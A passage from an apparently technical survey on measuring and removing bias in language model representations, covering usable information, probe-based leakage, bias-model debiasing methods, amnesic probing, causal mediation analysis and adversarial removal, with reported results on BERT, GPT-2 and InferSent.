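Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures this change. They first fix a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is

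I_V(Z → B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B | Z)

where H_V(B) is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(B | Z) is the lowest it can achieve with Z. In the example, if V contains only linear classifiers, usable information rises from zero to one bit. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals mutual information and does not change.

Xu and colleagues compare this to intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the enemy's plans, but they are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. Decryption makes the information usable without adding to it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from text.

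Usable information is defined by the best predictor in V, whereas compression also depends on how many examples are needed to find that predictor. With limited data, a probe can fail to find it. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's vectors and simpler word vectors contain about parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much as the simpler ones, but the estimates were slightly lower for BERT in six of the languages because the probes had too little data to extract all the information. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Their bound on this error is looser for richer sets of predictors.

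### Gender across pretrained models and layers

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used compression to trace gender through several models layer by layer. Their probing dataset paired representations of 396,347 biographies from Bias in Bios with each person's gender. They tested two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and the Jina embedding models. For every layer, they also probed a copy of the model with random weights, and counted the layer as biased if its compression was clearly higher than the copy's.

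The models followed the same pattern. Compression of gender fell through the early and middle layers, dropped below the random copy's value, usually near the end, and then rose to its highest value in the final layer, 23.47 in BERT-base and 23.08 in BERT-large. The paper's definition inverts the ratio, but the figures make sense only with the uniform code's length as the numerator. At a compression of 23.47, the code uses an average of about 0.04 bits to convey each person's gender.

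The dip in compression supports the claim that gender becomes harder for this kind of probe to extract and then easier again. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar make a stronger claim than compression supports, describing the dip as the models suppressing gender and then reintroducing it. They also conclude that larger models store more gender information. BERT-large did have high compression in its first layer, unlike BERT-base, but BERT-base had slightly higher compression in the final layer.

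A high probe score does not prove stereotyping either. A single "she" or "her" reveals the gender of a biography's subject, and a model needs to keep track of such words to follow the text. Under this definition, that ability would count as bias.

Training BERT-large from scratch on text with gendered words replaced cut final-layer compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying the same treatment after pretraining cut it only to 20.34. A compression of 11.98 still means about 0.08 bits per biography, so gender remained very easy to extract even from the best of these models. Raising the dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, increased compression in BERT-base to 24.63 when applied after pretraining.

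Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the compression of gender more reliably. After Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the models to predict occupations, it fell substantially, often below that of the random copies. But Mendelson and Belinkov found that fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract. One plausible reason for the difference is that overlap is a strong clue to the label in MultiNLI, while gender adds little to the prediction of an occupation once a biography has described the person's work.

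### What a leakage figure depends on

After using a removal method, researchers usually train a new probe, called an adversary, to recover the bias. Leakage is the amount by which this probe's accuracy exceeds chance. The same representation can give very different leakage figures depending on the probe family, the layer, the sample size and the chance baseline.

A removal method can hide a bias from one family of probes but leave it recoverable by others. Xu and colleagues trained representations of three tabular datasets so that one type of neural network could not recover a sensitive attribute. The protection worked against that type but failed against others. Linear probes are also not always the easiest way to extract a property. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) chose the probe separately for each task and representation, using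 a Bayesian score that balances fit against complexity. The best choice varied considerably, and for BERT it was sometimes nonlinear. With this procedure, no random representation beat a pretrained one on any of their 28 tasks.

The choice of layer matters because different signals peak in different layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed all 28 layers of a small Llama model for the gender of the name at the end of a message. Accuracy peaked at 71.7% in layer 5 and was between 61% and 68% in most later layers. Probes for gender-associated wording stayed above 96% up to the last layer. An audit of only the final layer would underestimate how well this model encodes the name's gender. In Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's models, however, gender is easiest to extract from the final layer.

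A null result from a probe is informative only if the sample is large enough and enough of the texts mention the attribute. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) tested six models, from GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. It measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random text from one group higher than a random text from the other, so chance is 0.5. AUC was about 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 when only a minority of the texts contained a word that identified the group.

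Much of this drop is unavoidable. If 30% of the texts in each group carry a marker, a pair with one text from each group has a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, chance of containing no marker, and the probe can then only guess. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUC is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 0.755. The model is no less biased than it was on the "He" and "She" pairs.

Hai and Li also derive how many test texts an audit needs. If n is that number, α is the share of texts with a marker, and s is the distance between the two groups' vectors in standard deviations, then for weak signals

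n ≈ (2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s × α))²

The two z values set the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed detections. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, they add up to about 2.49. If s is 1 and one text in ten carries a marker, the audit needs about 2,600 texts. If only one in twenty does, it needs four times as many. When a smaller audit finds nothing, Hai and Li recommend reporting the result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

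Training examples for a probe can be scarcest for the models that show the least bias in their answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neither. Models that scored well on the benchmark gave so few stereotyped or anti-stereotyped answers that the probes had little to learn from.

How much of a probe's accuracy counts as leakage depends on the baseline. The 88.8% accuracy for overlap in fine-tuned BERT is 38.8 points above guessing but only 29.1 above the random encoder. Chance accuracy also varies from sample to sample, and a careless test can mistake that variation for bias. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, using a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate. When they treated five splits of the same data as independent experiments, the rate rose to between 22% and 37%.

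## The difference between encoding a bias and using it

People who debias a model usually want to change its behaviour, which can become less biased even as the bias becomes easier for a probe to extract. The best evidence for this comes from methods that change only the loss on the model's predictions, without directly constraining the representation.

### Training against a bias model

These methods use a bias model, a deliberately weak classifier that predicts the label from the shortcut. For natural language inference, it might receive only the hypothesis, without the premise, or a few numbers measuring word overlap between the two sentences. The main model, usually BERT, receives the full text. During training, the bias model's predictions alter the main model's loss so that examples the shortcut solves count for less. Afterwards, engineers discard the bias model.

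Building a bias model by hand requires someone to identify the shortcut first. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this step by training a weak general-purpose network on MultiNLI. The network learned the already known negation and overlap shortcuts.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, tested two ways of using the bias model. The first is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the main model gives label k the probability p_k and the bias model gives it b_k, the combined probability is

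q_k = p_k b_k / Σⱼ pⱼ bⱼ

The loss is −log q_y, where y is the correct label. Its effect is visible in the gradient on the main model's logits, the scores u_k that it converts into probabilities. Since p_k is proportional to e^(u_k), multiplying by b_k is the same as adding log b_k to each score, and the usual formula for this kind of loss still holds:

∂L/∂u_y = q_y − 1

Suppose there are three labels and the main model gives each a probability of 1/3, as it might at the start of training. The p terms then cancel, so q_y equals b_y. Without a bias model, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the gradient shrinks to 0.2 and the main model learns little from the example. If the bias model gives it 0.1, the gradient grows to 0.9.

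The second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by a weight:

L = −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y

The focusing parameter γ sets how strongly debiased focal loss discounts easy examples, and γ = 0 gives ordinary training. With the usual value of 2, the weight is 0.04 when the bias model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8, and 0.81 when that probability is 0.1. The gradients in the same example are then 0.03 and 0.54. Debiased focal loss can only reduce an example's influence, whereas a product of experts can also increase it.

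The table gives Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' BERT results as percentages. The bias model used overlap features for HANS and only the hypothesis or claim for the other challenge sets.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| HANS | 61.9 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| SNLI | 90.5 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 80.5 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
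| FEVER | 86.0 | 86.5 | 83.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 56.5 | 66.3 | 64.0 |

Both methods improved performance on every challenge set, but usually reduced it slightly on ordinary test data. Raising γ to 3 brought HANS accuracy to 72.0% and lowered MultiNLI accuracy to 82.8%, but the team chose that value using HANS scores, so the gain is somewhat inflated.

Confidence regularisation tries to avoid the cost. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train an ordinary BERT, the teacher, and record the probabilities t_k it gives each training example. They then flatten those probabilities according to how well the bias model does on the example:

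s_k = t_k^(1 − β) / Σⱼ tⱼ^(1 − β)

Here β is the probability that the bias model gives the correct label. A second BERT, the main model, trains to reproduce the s values instead of the original labels. For example, if the teacher's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and β is 0.8, the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If β is 0.1, they stay close to the teacher's, at 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06. The main model still learns from every example, but it learns to make less confident predictions when the shortcut alone would have given the answer.

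Confidence regularisation raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MultiNLI accuracy at 84.3%. A product of experts did as well on HANS (69.2%) but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set. Part of the gain from confidence regularisation is unrelated to the shortcut, because training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, with no bias model, raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

Researchers still use these methods. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) combines a product of experts with a weighting function that adjusts the influence of a hypothesis-only bias model. *BLIND* (2022) adapts debiased focal loss to social bias. Its auxiliary model is trained on a separate task that indicates bias. One version needs no demographic labels.

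### Better predictions, more extractable bias

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether models that score better on HANS have learned better features. They applied linear probes to the representations of debiased BERT models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, with five random seeds for each model. They debiased the models using the three methods described above, combined with several kinds of bias model. Some bias models used hand-chosen features. Others used either TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, or a full-sized BERT trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

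Besides overlap and negation, they probed for subsequence bias, which a sentence pair has if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. They compared the compression of each bias (how easily a probe extracts it) with accuracy on the HANS pairs that have the same property but whose premise does not entail the hypothesis. The table shows some of their MultiNLI results.

| Training method | Bias model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy |
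|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | Overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT, few examples | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, trained first | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

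The best method against subsequence bias raised HANS accuracy from 6.5% to 57.6%, while compression rose from 3.2 to 4.7. All eight debiased models in this experiment had higher compression than ordinary fine-tuned BERT for both biases. Strengthening the debiasing by raising the focusing parameter of debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 made both biases easier to extract.

One possible explanation is that debiased models encode everything about a sentence more clearly. To test this, Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MultiNLI models for nine linguistic properties, such as verb tense and sentence length, using the standard SentEval probing tasks. They judged the differences from ordinary fine-tuned BERT to be slight and mostly within the noise, but average compression was higher for all nine properties. It rose most for sentence length, from 1.49 to 2.24, though the 1.49 is very uncertain, with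 a standard deviation of 1.2. The other eight properties rose by at most about 7%, for example from 2.38 to 2.52 for tense and from 1.83 to 1.96 for the number of the subject. A small general improvement is therefore possible, but these eight rises are far smaller than the average rise of about a third for overlap.

The link between robustness and extractability is weaker across methods than within a single method. For each combination of bias and dataset, Mendelson and Belinkov correlated the models' compression with their improvement on the challenge set. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation on MultiNLI was −0.26. Each covers only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 with eight models, 0.754 with seven and 0.81 with six, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is better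 evidence.

Even that comparison has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation lowered the compression of overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 but raised HANS accuracy from 48.4% to 62.0%. Debiased focal loss with a TinyBERT trained first also lowered compression and improved accuracy, though by less. So a model can become more robust without making the bias easier to extract. Conversely, one model's compression of negation on MultiNLI rose from 2.42 to 2.68 while its accuracy on the hard subset fell from 76.7% to 75.6%. On FEVER, where compression started at 2.97 and no debiased model exceeded 3.31, several increases are smaller than the variation between seeds.

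A later replication supports the main result. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the same three datasets with product of experts, confidence regularisation and reweighting (debiased focal loss with γ = 1), using the same TinyBERT bias model for all three methods. The debiased model had higher average compression than the ordinarily fine-tuned model in all 21 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 2.47 against 2.44. The replication is not fully independent, because it followed Mendelson and Belinkov's probing procedure.

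Lyu and colleagues' own method is the clearest counterexample. It compares training examples with one another and acts on the representations directly. On MultiNLI, it lowered the compression of overlap from 3.29 to 2.79 and raised HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%. A model can therefore become more robust without its bias becoming easier to extract, and the rise in extractability under bias-model methods probably comes from how those methods work.

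### Why the bias becomes easier to extract

A model may need to detect a shortcut in order to discount it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) showed this in a synthetic experiment in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They gave each MultiNLI hypothesis an extra token that usually indicated the label. In 20% of examples the token was random, and a second token marked those cases. The bias model received only the first token, so it made confident predictions even when that token was random. A main model trained with a product of experts learned to cancel out those predictions. When the second token marked the first as random, the main model gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%. A model that ignored the first token would have given that label 33%, so the main model must have used the token to lower the probability.

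This follows from the assumption behind a product of experts. Clark and colleagues show that multiplying the two models' probabilities is justified if the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent given the label. The main model then doesn't need to represent the shortcut. When the assumption fails, or the bias model is overconfident, the main model can lower its loss by correcting the bias model's errors. In a variant called learned-mixin, the main model sets the bias model's weight on each example. This brought the average probability in the synthetic test to 34.5%, close to the target of 33%.

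Debiased focal loss can encourage the main model to detect the shortcut even when the bias model is accurate. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples where overlap goes with entailment and 261 where it does not. Suppose the bias model has learned these frequencies exactly and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two labels. The table shows entailment's resulting share of the total weight on these 2,419 examples.

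| Focusing parameter γ | Entailment's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 89% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 1% |

At γ = 2, which Mendelson and Belinkov used for most of their models, overlap is strong evidence against entailment. A model that minimises this loss still has to detect overlap, because overlap still predicts the label, but in the opposite direction. As γ rises further, this reversed shortcut becomes more reliable, which would explain why compression also rises. Real bias models are more complicated than this one, so the calculation shows a tendency but not the size of the effect.

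A reversed shortcut would also inflate the HANS scores in Mendelson and Belinkov's study, which count only pairs where the answer is "not entailment". A model that answered "not entailment" whenever the sentences' words overlapped would score 100% on those pairs, but only 50% on the full HANS set, where half the pairs are entailment. The 69.3% that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report on the full set for debiased focal loss must therefore include some real improvement.

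Some debiased models seem to have the opposite bias. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions and tested it on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. Debiasing the model with a product of experts raised accuracy on the non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on the duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%.

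With confidence regularisation, the training targets contain information about the bias. If the teacher gives two examples the same probabilities but the shortcut solves only one of them, the main model has to produce different outputs for them, so its representation must distinguish them. The replication fits this account. Confidence regularisation produced the highest compression in all seven combinations of bias and dataset, but on MultiNLI and FEVER it improved challenge-set accuracy less than the other two bias-model methods did.

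Mendelson and Belinkov suggest a more benign explanation, that a model may need information about negation to interpret a sentence properly, just as it needs to know which words two sentences share. The SentEval results don't test this, because none of the nine properties concerns the relation between two sentences. Researchers would have to remove information about word overlap from a debiased model's representations and see which predictions change to decide between these explanations.

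### Contrary evidence from gender bias

Other studies have found that extractability is a useful warning sign. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) compared models that had become less biased in predicting occupations or resolving pronouns, then retrained them. Among the occupation models, the one trained on biographies without gendered words regained the least bias, and gender was also the hardest to extract from it, as measured by compression. A model trained on a subsample of the data regained more. The paper concludes that debiasing is superficial when gender remains easy to extract. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of models that search for relevant texts, argues that a model is at risk of using gender as a shortcut when gender is easier to extract than the information the task needs and the training data rewards the shortcut.

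These findings are compatible with Mendelson and Belinkov's. A debiased model can leave an easily extracted bias unused because its training discouraged relying on that bias. During retraining, the model can again learn to use anything its representations contain, and an easily extracted bias is the easiest to learn. Extractability may therefore predict what a model could learn from further training better than it predicts the model's current behavior.

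### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's representations and measuring how the predictions change. They train a linear probe to predict the property, project out the directions the probe relies on, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. Then they feed the altered representations to the rest of the model.

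Any damage to a vector could harm predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions as a control. The property matters only if removing it does more harm than removing the random directions. In a second control, they give the correct value of the property back to the model and retrain the final step. If performance recovers, the property's absence is enough to explain the loss.

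They applied this to BERT's last layer with six grammatical and semantic properties. BERT had to predict each word of a text while the word was still visible, and it was right about 94% of the time. The last two columns show its accuracy after each kind of removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
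| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe recovered phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer well above chance, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions, so they did not depend on it there. They clearly did depend on parts of speech. Removing coarse part-of-speech information made BERT replace "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say" in some sentences. Restoring the part of speech brought accuracy to 97.3%, higher than the original 94.1% because the retraining in this control adds 3 to 4 points by itself.

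Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (0.085), but six points are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general. The case for separating them rests on phrase boundaries, where the result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. BERT apparently makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from context.

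The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Adding the relation back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the procedure had destroyed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues themselves raise two more general objections. The projection removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model might still use the property in another form. It may also remove features that merely correlate with the property, so a drop in accuracy would not prove that the model used the property itself. When they removed the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points. Anyone who removes a bias from an early layer should therefore check the later ones too.

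### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, intervene on parts of a model instead of removing a property from a whole layer. Their method comes from medicine, where a treatment such as a drug may affect a patient's health both directly and through a mediator, such as the aspirin a patient takes for headaches the drug causes. In a language model, the treatment is a change in the text, and the mediator is a neuron (a single number in a vector) or an attention head (a part of a layer that controls how much each token draws on the others).

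They start from a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and measure bias as a ratio, y = p(he) / p(she). In their example, GPT-2 gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and y is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find a neuron's indirect effect, researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". If y rises, information about gender passes through that neuron. To find the direct effect, they replace "nurse" with "man" in the prompt but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

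The experiments on attention heads swapped the pronoun in WinoBias sentences and measured how the model's preference between two continuations changed. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on ten of the 144 heads, chosen one at a time for their contribution, had the same effect as intervening on all of them. The first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other heads reduce the effect. In the experiments with occupation prompts, changing about 4% of the neurons had the same effect as changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word vectors or the first layer.

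In the same model, changing all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3, but their separate effects add up to only 4.0. A search for single neurons responsible for gender bias can therefore find very little in a model that depends heavily on gender. For attention heads, by contrast, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect.

The total effect includes both stereotyping and the ordinary ability to match a pronoun to a word such as "man". Suppose a model has no stereotype about nurses and gives "he" and "she" equal probability, so y is 1. Changing "nurse" to "man" should still make "he" more likely, and if y rose to 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1. The method therefore partly traces an ability that a debiased model should keep.

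The choice of examples also affects the result. For the main analysis of WinoBias, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 sentences for the small GPT-2 and raised the average effect from 0.115 to 0.249. Most of the experiments treat gender as binary. The pattern was less clear in models that fill in missing words, such as BERT. In a large BERT, a few heads dominated under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

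*What Changed?* (2022) applies the method to versions of GPT-2 before and after debiasing, which comes closer to showing whether debiasing changed how the models use gender. The debiased models' predictions were less sensitive to gender, and the neurons that changed most were in the first two layers. But the most influential attention heads were in different layers in different models, so a list of the heads that carry gender information in one model may be wrong for its debiased version.

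## Training an encoder to drop bias information

Methods that use a bias model do not limit what a representation contains. A more direct approach adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the amount of bias information in the representation, so that the encoder learns to support the task without encoding the bias. This amount must be estimated, and the main weakness of these methods is that the estimate can be too low.

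### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training uses a classifier to make the estimate. Three networks train at the same time. The encoder R turns a text x into a representation z, the task head F predicts the task label y from z, and the adversary A predicts the bias label b from the same z. The combined objective is

min over R and F, max over A: L_task(F(R(x)), y) − λ L_bias(A(R(x)), b)

where each L is a classification loss and λ sets the weight on hiding the bias. Because of the minus sign, the best adversary is the one with the lowest loss, while the encoder does better when the adversary's loss is high.

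The usual way to train the encoder, head and adversary together is gradient reversal, a technique from 2015. In the forward pass, the encoder computes z, and the head and the adversary each make a prediction from it. In the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, an extra layer between the adversary and the encoder multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary's own weights still receive the ordinary gradient, so it learns to predict better, while the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse.

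Suppose z is a single number, 0.5, and the adversary gives group 1 the probability σ(wz), where w is 2. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a text from group 1, the probability is 0.73, and the gradient of the adversary's loss is −0.13 for w and −0.54 for z. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 2.01, which makes the adversary slightly better. An ordinary update would also raise z to 0.55. With λ at 1, the reversed gradient instead lowers z to 0.45, closer to 0, where the adversary can only guess.

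### Why a new classifier recovers the attribute

Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal on their tweet classifiers, with an adversary that had one hidden layer. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50%, which is chance in their balanced data, and stayed there. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same texts. When the encoder was trained to predict sentiment and remove information about race, after 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time and the new classifier 56.0%.

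| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | New classifier, no adversary | New classifier, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The gender and age labels come from PAN16, a dataset of tweets by 436 users. Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage of race in the sentiment task but little of the leakage of gender. The reduction in race leakage also looked smaller on new texts. With 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a classifier recovered race 59.7% of the time.

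The encoder failed to hide race even in the texts used to train it and the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested new classifiers on those texts, and the classifiers recovered race 62.2% of the time. The failure was therefore not due to overfitting, in which the encoder would hide race in its training texts but not in others.

A more likely explanation is that the adversary has to learn from representations that keep changing. Suppose the representation z is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and the adversary has learned this rule. The encoder can then swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong without removing any information. The adversary learns the new rule, the encoder swaps the signs back, and the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%. Real encoders have many more ways to change the representation without removing information. A classifier trained on a frozen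 encoder has a fixed rule to learn.

A perfect adversary would avoid the problem, because raising its loss would lower the mutual information between z and the bias by the same amount. But a real adversary, like any probe, gives only a lower bound on that information. The encoder can reduce this bound to zero while the information itself stays high.

Rare words may also help explain why race can still be recovered. New classifiers consistently recovered race from some tweets, and these contained rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appear too rarely for the encoder to learn to remove the information they carry.

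### Hiding the label from the hypothesis

An adversary can also be trained without bias labels. In natural language inference, a model should not be able to tell from the hypothesis alone whether the premise implies it. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains an adversary to predict the task label from the hypothesis representation. This covers every shortcut in the hypothesis, including ones nobody has listed. The encoder is InferSent, a recurrent model that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately.

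The ordinary model scored 84.2% on the SNLI test set and 68.0% on the hard subset. The adversary lowered test accuracy only to 83.6%, but it did not produce the expected improvement on the hard subset. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* that models trained this way did better on other inference datasets but worse on SNLI's hard subset.

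Most of the bias was also still recoverable. A new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis representations did almost as well as a full model trained on hypotheses alone. A classifier reached 63.3% accuracy even when the encoder had random weights, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Belinkov and colleagues suspect the cause is the pretrained word vectors, which already carry much of this information and were not updated during training.

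Their second method replaces the premise in some training examples with a random one. A correct answer to such an example probably comes from the hypothesis alone, so the method reverses the gradient that reaches the hypothesis encoder. At strong settings, a new classifier recovered less from this encoder than from the random encoder. But even the version that did best on validation data scored only 78.3% on the test set and 55.6% on the hard subset. The larger drop on the hard subset suggests that the encoder lost useful information about the hypothesis. Part of the cause may be that the method penalises some right answers, since a neutral pair often remains neutral with a different premise.

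The effect on individual words was erratic. At a moderate setting, the model predicted "contradiction" 53% less often than the ordinary model when the hypothesis contained "sleeping", a word that usually goes with that label in SNLI. When every training premise was random, it predicted "contradiction" for these hypotheses 81% more often than the ordinary model.

### Several adversaries

Several adversaries with different starting weights may be harder for an encoder to evade than one. Elazar and Goldberg found that five adversaries reduced recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the model could not learn the task. Neither larger adversaries nor a higher λ helped in that task, and at λ = 5 sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls adversarial training "hard to get right"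 because the wrong settings make training diverge quickly.

Stacey and colleagues had more success with the hypothesis-only bias. They trained InferSent on SNLI with up to 20 adversaries and averaged the adversaries' losses. They then froze the encoder and trained 20 new linear classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis representation. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy at each of four representation sizes.

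| Adversaries during training | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| 5 | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Larger representations needed more adversaries to remove the bias information, probably because they have more directions that can store it. With one adversary, a very high λ also reduced the bias, but task accuracy collapsed. With 20 adversaries, task accuracy stayed high even at the highest λ.

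These adversaries were linear, and they hid the bias mainly from linear classifiers. On 512-dimensional representations trained with five of them, a new linear classifier reached 44% accuracy, but a classifier with two nonlinear layers reached 66%, which matches a linear classifier's accuracy on representations trained without debiasing. Training with nonlinear adversaries lowered the nonlinear classifier's accuracy only to 60%. Stacey and colleagues therefore recommend training with adversaries at least as complex as the classifier that might later exploit the bias.

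With 20 adversaries, accuracy improved by an average of 2.5 points across SNLI and 12 other test sets, compared with 1.6 for one adversary and 1.2 for a product of experts. Most of the gain came from two test sets on which the ordinary model scored below 40%. Without them, the average gain is 0.6 points for 20 adversaries and 0.5 for the product of experts. On SNLI's hard subset, the product of experts gained 4.2 points and the adversaries gained 1.7, but on ordinary SNLI the product of experts lost 3.9 points while the adversaries gained 0.8. These results only weakly support Stacey and colleagues' conclusion that removing more bias from the representation improves generalisation.

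Separate adversaries may all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that pushes the adversaries' hidden layers to be orthogonal:

L_diff = λ_diff × (sum over pairs i ≠ j of ‖hᵢᵀ hⱼ‖²)

Here hᵢ holds the hidden values of adversary i for a batch of texts. The penalty is zero when no hidden unit of one adversary is correlated with a hidden unit of another, so each adversary has to detect the bias from different cues.

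They tested this on tweets labelled for sentiment and dialect. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, while the test data were balanced. The model consisted of DeepMoji, a pretrained encoder that was kept fixed, followed by two trainable layers. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialects in the share of positive examples the model recognised. The last two columns give a linear probe's accuracy at recovering the dialect.

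| Training method | Task accuracy | Gap | Probe on last hidden layer | Probe on output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

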